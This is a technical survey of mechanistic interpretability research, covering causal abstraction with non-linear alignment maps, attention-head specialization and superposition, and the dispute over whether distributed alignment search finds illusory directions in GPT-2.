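*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong when researchers respond to non-linear codes by dropping the linear assumption and searching for any code at all. The paper studies *causal abstraction*, in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An *alignment map* φ translates the network's hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Researchers swap those coordinates between two inputs, translate back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish running. They score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, as InterpBench does. Usually φ is a rotation, which builds in the linear hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction requires only that φ can be inverted.

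Their theorem says that any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, if five assumptions hold:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gets the task right.

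The result covers interventions that use values some input could have produced. Roughly, it holds because each hidden state identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can act as a giant lookup table. The map can find the input, itself compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and pick a hidden state that makes the network give that output. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

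Their experiments dropped the theorem's fifth assumption. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task from GPT-2 Small. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. For φ they trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers. This network matched the algorithm to the models almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's.

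A model with random weights is a simple counterexample to the claim that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map matches the two perfectly. The match is nearly perfect, but the network has learned nothing. The obvious fix is to require a linear map, which makes explicit an assumption that most papers leave unstated. The conclusion is then only as reliable as the hypothesis that the feature is linear, and on the small GRUs a linear test would have missed the code altogether. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

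Their results suggest another safeguard, which is to test the map on names that did not appear in its training sentences. The nonlinear map failed this test, as one would expect if it had memorized particular names. Flexible maps also failed on a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are alike. No map they trained could match the network to an algorithm that copies the first input, and accuracy stayed near 50%. They attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

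The onion experiment also shows that researchers can drop the assumption of linearity without allowing every possible map. Csordás and colleagues proposed one specific nonlinear code, which could have failed and mostly did on the 64-unit control networks. At that size, the magnitude edit has 2,176 learned numbers, fewer than the 4,096 entries in the linear test's rotation matrix, so extra flexibility can't explain why the edit worked where the linear test failed.

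## Head specialization: transformers that solve a task without readable heads

Besides claims about how a network stores information, such as the linear representation hypothesis, researchers make claims about which components use it. In transformers, these claims are often about attention heads. For example, researchers describe the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small as attending to a name and copying it. Such descriptions usually assume that a head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight each position gives to the positions before it, shows what the head does. They also usually assume that the single head is the right unit of analysis, so that each head has one job and each job belongs to one head. Either assumption can be false while the other is true, since a head may have a single job that its pattern doesn't reveal, and several heads with clear patterns may share one job.

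### Matching brackets with a stack

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, used bracket matching to test the claim about attention patterns. "Myopic" is their word for methods that examine one component at a time. Their strings contain several types of bracket, which must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. With only one type of bracket, a network can solve the task by counting, as one of Huang and colleagues' trained models did. With several types, it must also track which type can close next. For example, after "( { [ ]", the only legal closing bracket is "}".

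The standard method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the bracket on top is always the next one to close. A transformer could imitate this with a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such *stack-like* patterns in trained transformers in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical analysis in 2021. A reader might naturally conclude from these results that any transformer that has mastered the task contains a head like this.

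### A solution with uniform attention

Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can match brackets in strings of any length even if its heads give equal weight to every position so far. The only restriction is a fixed limit on nesting depth.

The first layer computes the depth, the number of brackets still open. Its head averages over a start marker and the n brackets so far. Each opening bracket contributes 1 to one coordinate and each closing bracket contributes −1. The start marker contributes 1 to a second coordinate. The averages are therefore depth/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1). Layer normalization removes the common factor, and the MLP layer can recover the depth from the ratio. Without the start marker, "(" and "((" would have the same average, so the network couldn't distinguish them.

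The second layer finds the bracket to close. Every combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. An opening bracket contributes a vector in that direction, and its closing partner contributes the opposite vector. For "( { [ ]", let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1:

| | Start | ( | { | [ | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after this token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention weight | ⅕ | ⅕ | ⅕ | ⅕ | ⅕ |
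| Vector it contributes | 0 | a | b | c | −c |

The vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, so the head outputs (a + b)/5, which layer normalization rescales to (a + b)/√2. The residual stream at the last position already contains the current depth, 2. The MLP layer therefore detects which depth-2 direction is present, here b, and outputs "}" as the legal closing bracket.

For the longer string "( { [ ] [ ] [ ]", the head outputs (a + b)/9, which normalization turns into the same vector as before. The number of finished pairs makes no difference. If the string ends with an opening bracket, as in "( [ ] {", the same cancellation leaves only the vectors for "(" and "{". The network doesn't need the head's output here, because the last token is the next bracket to close.

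The attention pattern of this network depends only on the length of the string, so it contains no information about brackets. The network therefore refutes the capacity claim that every transformer that matches brackets has a stack-like head. It does not refute the broader claim that people can understand how a transformer matches brackets. The mechanism is fairly simple, but most of it lies in the vectors that the heads copy and in the MLP layers. Chiang and Cholak's handwritten PARITY network also has a head with this uniform pattern in its first layer, but uses it for a different purpose.

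### What every solution has in common

Wen and colleagues also looked for a property that all solutions share. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket, and wrote e(x) for this output. When the current bracket is q, the second layer's head gives an earlier bracket x the score e(x)ᵀW e(q), where W combines the head's key and query matrices. The *balance condition* is

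[e(open) − e(close)]ᵀ W [e(q₁) − e(q₂)] = 0

for every matching pair of brackets, and for any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂ that leave at least one bracket open.

An opening bracket and its partner may have different scores, but the difference s must be the same for every q. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the opening bracket always gets eˢ times the weight of its partner. If the partner's vector is eˢ times as long and points the opposite way, the two contributions still cancel. Uniform attention is the special case where s is 0 for every pair, but the condition allows many other patterns.

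To prove that the condition is necessary, Wen and colleagues pad a string with matching pairs of brackets. Suppose a matching pair doesn't cancel and leaves a remainder r, and let v be the sum of all the other contributions. After β extra copies of the pair, the head's output points in the direction of v + βr. As β grows, this direction approaches that of r, and the information in v about unmatched brackets is lost. The correct answer still depends on those brackets, so a network that is right at every length must have r = 0. For a network that is only nearly optimal on strings of length N, they prove a weaker result, that the remainder must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N.

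This replaces a false capacity claim with a true one. Solutions in this class don't need a stack-like head, but they must all be balanced, except in degenerate cases where some brackets contribute nothing. The condition also involves the first layer's output, so nobody can check it by looking at a few attention patterns.

### A single weight matrix is not enough

Other researchers interpret a network's weights, which do not change from one input to the next. Wen and colleagues proved that a single weight matrix can't identify a network either. They considered two transformers, T₁ and T₂, each with L layers, which may perform completely different tasks, and a larger transformer with 4L layers and random weights. For any one matrix in the larger transformer, with high probability, setting some of the transformer's weights to zero can make it closely approximate T₁, and setting a different selection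 to zero can make it closely approximate T₂, with the chosen matrix identical in both cases.

The proof uses the fact that a large enough collection of random numbers has a subset that adds up to almost any moderate target. Two random layers can therefore be pruned until they behave like one layer of T₁. Doing this for every layer of T₁ uses 2L layers, and the remaining 2L can be pruned until they pass on their input almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network, so the layer containing the chosen matrix can be a pass-through layer in both versions, and the matrix then plays no part in either task.

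The theorem shows that one matrix isn't enough to infer what the whole network does. The matrices of trained networks may still be informative, since the theorem concerns a pruned random network with half its layers idle, which resembles a trained network even less than Tracr's compiled models do.

### What training produces

Wen and colleagues then trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, nested at most four deep. On strings like these, every model predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Their attention patterns were typically not stack-like and changed with the random seed, learning rate and position encoding.

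Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two models by adding up the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random seeds, the average was 2.20 for models with a position code and 2.27 for models without one, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The averages would have been close to zero if nearly all the models had been stack-like, but they don't show what share of the models were. When the first layer was fixed so that it output only type and depth, in one particular encoding, the average fell to 0.24. Most patterns in experiments with such a first layer were still not stack-like, so models can have similar attention patterns that differ from those of the textbook method.

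In practice, models also learned the task with more than 99% accuracy when Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform.

On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, ordinary models did much worse, so those without stack-like heads may never have learned the right algorithm. But the construction with uniform attention is correct at every length, which shows that stack-like heads aren't necessary in principle. Models that violated the balance condition more were also less accurate on long strings, which suggests that balance matters there. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing their predictions when finished brackets were added in front of a string. The penalized models were more balanced and more accurate on long strings. However, the penalty directly trains models to ignore finished brackets, which long strings require, so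 the experiment doesn't establish that balance by itself caused the improvement.

Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that readable patterns can emerge, and they say their results don't contradict research that analyzes the circuits of a particular model. Their theorems describe which solutions exist, not which ones training tends to find. They argue that larger transformers have the same problem, because extra layers can pass their input through unchanged, so the set of solutions can only grow. This is right about what larger transformers can represent, but training might still tend to find the more readable solutions in the larger set.

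### Readable patterns that mislead

A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. For example, setting a transformer's final output matrix to zero leaves all of its attention patterns unchanged, but the output no longer depends on them.

Wen and colleagues found similar cases in trained networks. They trained transformers to copy strings of brackets, so the correct output at each position is the token already there. A one-layer model that did this with over 90% accuracy seemed to attend only to closing brackets. A four-layer model with over 96% accuracy had one layer that attended to certain types of bracket and another that attended to closing brackets. None of this attention helps with copying, because the right token is already in the residual stream. Another four-layer model mixed such patterns with attention to the current position, which does solve the task.

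Researchers can keep the claim that a head's attention pattern shows its job if they add the conditions that these cases violate, by also showing what the head copies and that later computation uses it. This is lemma incorporation. Wang and colleagues had already done something similar for the name-mover heads, since their evidence included what the heads write and the effect of patching them. The pattern is then only part of the evidence, and the rest depends on how reliable patching is.

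### Two tasks shared by three heads

These arguments leave open whether the single head is the right unit. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks for *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, and in these networks the answer to that question depended on the number of heads. Each network had one attention layer and received 40 examples, each made up of some input numbers and a result. The result was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, with new weights for every set of examples. The network then had to predict the result for a new set of inputs, the query.

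For a single task, the trained heads work in pairs. A "positive" head gives more weight to examples that are similar to the query, and a "negative" head gives more weight to examples that are dissimilar. Each head averages the examples' results using its own weights, and the network subtracts one average from the other:

prediction = μ × (average from the positive head − average from the negative head)

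In one experiment with five inputs, μ was about 3.5 and the heads' weights stayed close to uniform. Under these conditions, the prediction is almost the same as the result of one step of gradient descent on the examples.

He, Pan and colleagues then gave the networks two tasks at once. Of the six inputs, the first task used x₁ to x₄ and the second used x₃ to x₆. With four heads, training gave each task its own pair of heads, and each pair compared examples only on the inputs that its task used. With three heads, every head contributed to both tasks. One head was negative for both tasks and another was positive for both. The third was negative for the first task and positive for the second.

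The round numbers below illustrate how this can work. They satisfy the same equations as the trained values, apart from an overall scale. A positive number in the first three columns means the head attends more to examples that match the query on those inputs, and a negative number means it attends more to examples that don't.

| | x₁, x₂ | x₃, x₄ | x₅, x₆ | Output weight, task 1 | Output weight, task 2 |
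|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

As long as the preferences are weak, a prediction's dependence on an input is the sum of each head's preference for that input multiplied by the head's output weight. For task 1, this gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 for x₁ and x₂, 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for x₃ and x₄, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for x₅ and x₆. The prediction for task 1 therefore does not depend on x₅ and x₆, as it should, even though heads 1 and 3 both compare examples on these inputs and write to task 1. The same calculation for task 2 gives 0, 3 and 3 for the same three pairs.

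No head in this network does only task 1 or only task 2. Removing head 3 changes the numbers for task 1 from 3, 3 and 0 to 2, 3 and 1, so the prediction starts to depend on inputs irrelevant to the task. The network is still easy to describe if one considers the three heads together.

Ordinary training produced this solution, but the networks had only one layer. He, Pan and colleagues tried only this one combination of three heads and two tasks, and the details varied between runs. Their results suggest that heads share jobs when there are too few heads to give each job its own. A language model presumably has many more jobs than heads.

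### Attention superposition in language models

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, look for the same kind of sharing in language models. They define an *attention unit* as an elementary operation that moves one kind of information between certain pairs of tokens. In *attention superposition*, the counterpart of superposition in activations, a unit can be spread over several heads, and a head can contain parts of several units.

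A toy model with known units shows that a transformer can solve a task without readable heads. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly studied it in a January 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. He, Wang and colleagues describe it as having five attention units in superposition over two heads. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say that a toy model of this kind was part of why Anthropic's interpretability team prioritized attention superposition.

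In a trained language model, nobody knows the true units, so He, Wang and colleagues had to estimate them. They trained a replacement for each attention layer to predict the original layer's output. Each layer of Pythia-160m has 12 heads, while its replacement has about 6,000, of which only 64 can be active at any token. Each of these small heads writes along a single direction, and they hoped each would correspond to one unit. They then calculated how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of the unit.

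The paper gives two different figures for the share of learned units that are spread across several heads. The main text gives about 25%. An appendix gives a more detailed breakdown, in which about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. By that breakdown, the share is about half, and 25% is the share spread across three or more heads.

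Both figures depend on whether the learned units are real. The replacement layers share query and key weights between groups of 64 heads, and He, Wang and colleagues concede that this raises doubts about whether one can understand the heads independently. Most of the learned heads are also inactive. Running the method on networks with planted units, such as the one with five units in two heads, would directly test whether it recovers those units.

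A learned unit can be spread across several heads without those heads having mixed jobs. One learned unit in Pythia-160m predicts the word "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier in the text. Two original heads contribute almost equally to it. Both also make this kind of prediction for other words, so each has a recognizable job, and the two jobs overlap on "you". This overlap is a much bigger problem for the claim that each job belongs to one head than for the claim that each head has one job.

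Other heads seem to serve several functions. He, Wang and colleagues mention successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also copy words, help form acronyms and take part in greater-than comparisons. They also cite an inspection of GPT-2's heads, which they say failed to interpret more than 90% of them.

Replacing heads with units resembles the monster-adjustment of polyhedra. It preserves the claim that attention consists of parts with one job each, but the parts are no longer the heads that engineers built into the network. Whether this is an improvement depends on how researchers count the new parts. Ludwig Matthiessen could add as many hidden faces as Euler's formula required. Researchers have less freedom because they must train the replacement layers to reproduce the original layer's output, but they still choose how many heads each replacement layer has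 and how many can be active.

### A toy example that turned out to have readable heads

One early example of attention superposition did not hold up. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers built a toy model that had to learn *skip-trigrams*, patterns of three tokens where any number of other tokens may come between the first and the second. For example, "keep … in" leads to "mind" and "keep … at" leads to "bay". Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, explain why this task seemed to force heads into superposition. When a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", what it copies depends only on "keep", so it can't favor "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The obvious solution is to use a separate head for each pattern, but if there are more patterns than heads, the heads seemingly have to share the patterns in some complicated way.

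A simpler solution uses two heads, however many patterns begin with "keep". The first head always attends to the current word and writes its usual completion, such as "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". The second head normally attends to the current word too, but writes the same completion with a negative sign, so the two outputs cancel. If "keep" appears earlier, the second head attends to "keep" instead and writes nothing, so the first head's completion is not cancelled.

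Both heads have a clear job. The first proposes a completion, and the second blocks it unless "keep" has appeared. Greenspan and Wynroe report that Anthropic's researchers found this kind of conditional when they analyzed a simpler, two-head version of their model. They concluded that the example was not really superposition, because the heads had separate roles.

The original argument depended on a claim about capacity, that no readable solution exists with so few heads. The two-head solution refutes that claim. This constructed network is therefore evidence for readable heads, unlike the one for bracket matching, which was evidence against them.

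Greenspan and Wynroe had built a toy model of their own, in which the heads seemed to be in superposition even though the copied information would be sufficient. A commenter on their post pointed out a simpler solution for this task too. One of the two replied that the work now seemed a lot less impressive, but that training still led to the more complicated solution, even with two heads that were large enough for the simple one. If so, the example is not evidence that superposition is necessary, but it is still evidence about what training finds.

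### When heads specialize

The best-known evidence for specialized heads comes from *induction heads*, which predict that a word will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, they predict "Potter" after "Harry". He, Wang and colleagues used a form of patching to measure how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160m contributes to this behavior. One head scored 4.00, and the next highest scored 0.89. They describe induction as a privileged case because a single head accounts for most of the behavior, and regard it as an open question why some units are concentrated in this way and others are not.

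Whether specialized heads are the most important depends on how researchers measure importance. Wen and colleagues compare two 2019 studies that seem to disagree. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while the rest of the model adapted, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable functions, such as attending to rare words or to words in a certain grammatical relation. Wen and colleagues suspect the difference comes from letting the other heads adapt. The surviving heads may also have changed during the process, so their clear functions are weak evidence about the original model.

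*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a theory of how heads come to differ during training. In the model, one token in each sequence contains a signal, the others contain only noise, and an attention layer has to output the token with the signal. The signal combines a few fixed directions in proportions that vary from sequence to sequence. Each head compares the tokens with a single learned vector, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. When the tokens have very many dimensions, a small set of equations describes the whole course of training.

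All the heads first move quickly toward the average signal, in a time that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, D. They start to specialize only later, after a time that grows in proportion to log D. Training pushes identical heads in the same direction, so they can separate only by amplifying small random differences. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to learn the average signal at around time 1 and separated at around time 10. They then learn the remaining directions one by one, starting with the one whose strength varies most between sequences. Sagitova and colleagues prove the first two phases under certain assumptions, including a weak average signal and small initial weights. They rely partly on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions for the later order of learning.

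In this theory, heads can specialize without becoming readable. If the signal has two directions, e₁ and e₂, and there are four heads, the heads settle on the four combinations e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂, −e₁ + e₂ and −e₁ − e₂. All four heads are different, but each responds to a mixture of both directions.

This mixing depends on how the heads normalize their attention. In standard softmax attention, each head's weights add up to 1, so a head that doesn't match the signal still adds noise to the output. Sagitova and colleagues propose normalizing over all the heads together, so heads with low scores contribute almost nothing. With this change, the heads tended to learn single directions. When the signal was images of handwritten digits, each of the ten heads learned a mixture of digits with standard softmax, while different heads learned distinct digits with the joint normalization.

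Language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use standard softmax, but the theory's prediction of mixtures may not carry over to them, because the theoretical model leaves out the residual stream, the output matrices and all deeper layers, any of which could change the result. Induction heads developed in Pythia-160m, so standard softmax does not rule out heads with a recognizable function.

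## Activation patching: a three-unit network in which a successful patch misleads

An attention pattern doesn't establish what a head does, so researchers usually add patching experiments. Most of these replace a whole component's output. But under the linear representation hypothesis a feature is a direction, which is only a small part of a component's activation, so researchers also patch single directions. They then make the inference claim that if patching along a direction changes the output as a change in the feature should, the network uses that direction to represent the feature. Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units in which the patch works perfectly but the conclusion looks false. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether it is false.

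### Patching along a direction

Let h_A and h_B be a component's activations on inputs A and B, and let v be a vector of length 1. *Subspace patching* along v, from A into B, gives B's activation the same projection onto v as A's and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Patching several perpendicular directions adds one such term for each. Patching a full set of perpendicular directions replaces h_B with h_A, which is ordinary activation patching, or *whole-state patching*.

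*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to choose v by gradient descent. As in interchange intervention training, a simple algorithm determines what the output should be after each patch, but DAS does not change the network's weights. It learns a rotation of the activation space, patches the first rotated coordinate or the first few, and adjusts the rotation until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm specifies. Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, as with InterpBench.

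Much of the appeal of DAS is that its search needs no prior theory of the network's internals. For the same reason, the search can return any direction that produces the right outputs.

### The three-unit network

The network takes a number x and has input weights (1, 0, 1), so its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x). Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

Unit 1 carries x, but its output weight is 0, so changing it cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *causally disconnected*. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value. Unit 3 carries x from the input to the output.

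We now patch from the input 3 into the input 1. The two states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and a patch that transfers the feature x should change the output from 1 to 3.

| Patched part | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |
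| Units 1 and 2 together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

In the fourth row, the projections of the two states onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 3/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to the state (1, 0, 1), giving (2, 1, 1) and an output of 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. This works for every pair of inputs, so DAS would give the direction a perfect score. Yet unit 3 still holds its old value, 1. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in unit 1, which does not affect the output, to switch on unit 2, which is otherwise never on.

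Patching units 1 and 2 together leaves the output unchanged, even though the plane they span contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The plane also contains the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Patching along one of these directions raises the output by 2 and patching along the other lowers it by 2, so patching along both has no net effect.

The patch has the largest effect when v mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs. This factor peaks at ½ when α is 45 degrees. Here the inputs differ by 2 in unit 1, so the patch moves unit 2 by 1, and the output weight of 2 makes up for the halving.

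### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads mainly signal to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal has two values, so a single direction could plausibly carry it. The prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". Patching the position signal from one prompt into the other should make the model favor the wrong name, "John".

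They ran DAS at the last token on the MLP in layer 8 and on the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP sits between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. The results below come from names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search did not use. A 100% fall in the logit difference removes the model's average preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it.

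| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the direction learned in the MLP layer has a considerable effect, but patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. About half of the learned direction lies in this disconnected space. The disconnected part separates the two name orders much better than the rest does, and removing it eliminates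 most of the effect.

A test with random weights supports the same reading. Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP random weights, ran DAS on its activations, and added the change the patch caused in its output to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so the effect seems to depend on where the layer is in the network rather than on what it computes.

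They expect this to happen in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer can usually write to the direction that carries the message, although it normally doesn't, and its neurons usually retain enough information about the stream to tell the inputs apart. The argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the effect on only two tasks.

The second task was factual recall in the larger model GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Other researchers had found that ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a simple change to one MLP layer's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The same effect may explain this. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's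 edits with an intervention on one direction, and the imitation stopped working once they removed the disconnected part. Using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in an edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

The residual-stream direction is their example of patching that does find what the model uses. Every part of the stream is connected to some later component, so they counted as disconnected the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend. Removing that part from the direction hardly changed the patch's effect. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token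 passes through the stream, so no signal can bypass the patch there, whereas signals can bypass a patch in the MLP layer.

Makelov and colleagues therefore keep the inference but add two conditions. The patch must still work without its disconnected part, and separate evidence must link the direction to the components that write it and read it. This is lemma incorporation, since the original inference relied on the unstated assumption that the difference between the inputs and the effect on the output came from the same place.

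### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the measurements but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had helped develop DAS. Their argument has several separate premises, some stronger than others.

They first object that the test rejects genuine directions. The three-unit network's output depends on its state only through (0, 2, 1), so every direction perpendicular to that vector is disconnected. Unit 3, or (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 3 into 1 along the connected part alone moves the output to 1.4, only 20% of the full change, so the test would classify unit 3 as an illusion even though it is the one direction that everybody considers genuine.

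The figure of 20% depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, restores the whole effect and gives an output of 3, although Wu and colleagues remark in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse. But the test can't pick out unit 3 with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the supposed illusion passes as well, because the output depends on only one direction, and any direction that affects it at all becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 after the removal and rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as unit 3. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions and removing the disconnected part still leaves many possible directions.

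The next premise generalizes this. Inputs move a network's state along certain directions (in the small network, along the line of states (x, 0, x)), and later layers ignore certain directions. The two sets of directions need not be perpendicular, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part too. This seems right, and it means that having such a part is no evidence against a direction, though an effect that depends on that part is still suspicious.

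Their most interesting argument changes the coordinates. Describe the state by its projections onto (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and unit 3. It becomes (x/√2, −x/√2, x), the output weights become (√2, √2, 1), and the output is

x − x + x = x.

The network is the same, but the "illusory" direction is now the first coordinate, which visibly carries x to the output. Patching it from x = 3 into x = 1 gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two ways, one of which the patch reveals.

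Makelov and colleagues had already gone further in an appendix, giving another rotation in which the "illusory" direction is the only coordinate that carries x to the output, a second coordinate is disconnected, and the third is dormant. In these coordinates, unit 3 is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, just as the supposed illusion was in the original coordinates. They concede that the distinction is artificial for this small network.

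The change of coordinates resembles the monster-adjustment of polyhedra, because the extra terms x and −x cancel however large x is. Nothing in the three-unit network favors one set of coordinates over another. Makelov and colleagues reply that GPT-2's architecture does favor one, because heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, and a rotation that made the MLP direction carry most of the signal would have to mix the layer's activations with the residual stream.

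The MLP layer might still contain two contributions that cancel. The paper acknowledges that this can't be ruled out but considers it unlikely, because randomly weighted layers and nearly every idle MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such pairs too.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch switches only 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answers. That is true, but GPT-2 starts from a difference of about 3.3 logits. Removing 46.7% of it, or about 1.5 logits, divides the odds in favor of the right name by more than four.

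Their own experiments make the low accuracy weaker evidence against the MLP layer. DAS switched no answers when they ran it on any single head in layer 8, but it reached about 48% accuracy on the layer's combined attention output. If 4% were low enough to dismiss the MLP layer, we would also have to dismiss every one of those heads, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads.

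The remaining objections concern how Makelov and colleagues ran their tests. Plots of how activations vary between inputs cannot establish causes, but the GPT-2 case doesn't rest on them, because the rows without the disconnected part come from actual patches. The objection about factual recall is more serious, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may encode only "give the other prompt's answer".

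When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment, they got 4% in the MLP layer and about 70% in the residual stream. The two sides therefore agree on the numbers, and neither believes that the MLP layer normally handles name position. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the later conference version of the criticism. In that version, Makelov and colleagues criticize "naïve approaches" to subspace patching and suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

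The two sides still disagree about what it takes for a network to use a direction. Wu and colleagues hold that a well-confirmed case of this kind would reveal latent causal structure that an interpretability method ought to find. Their critics require that the structure contribute to the network's computation in an unpatched run.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz treated part of this dispute as a question of effect size. Patching one direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the output much more than patching the whole layer did. They found that published DAS results often show the same pattern, and asked whether the excess comes from the network or from the method. They used whole-state patching at the same place as their baseline because it involves no training and so can only transfer what the network put there.

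Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small moves in each direction. To first order, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The effects of patching each direction in any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching a single direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way by the difference.

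The formula is exact for the three-unit network because the network is linear. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), units 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0, 0 and 2. In the rotated coordinates, the contributions are 2, −2 and 2. Both sets add up to 2, the effect of patching all three units together.

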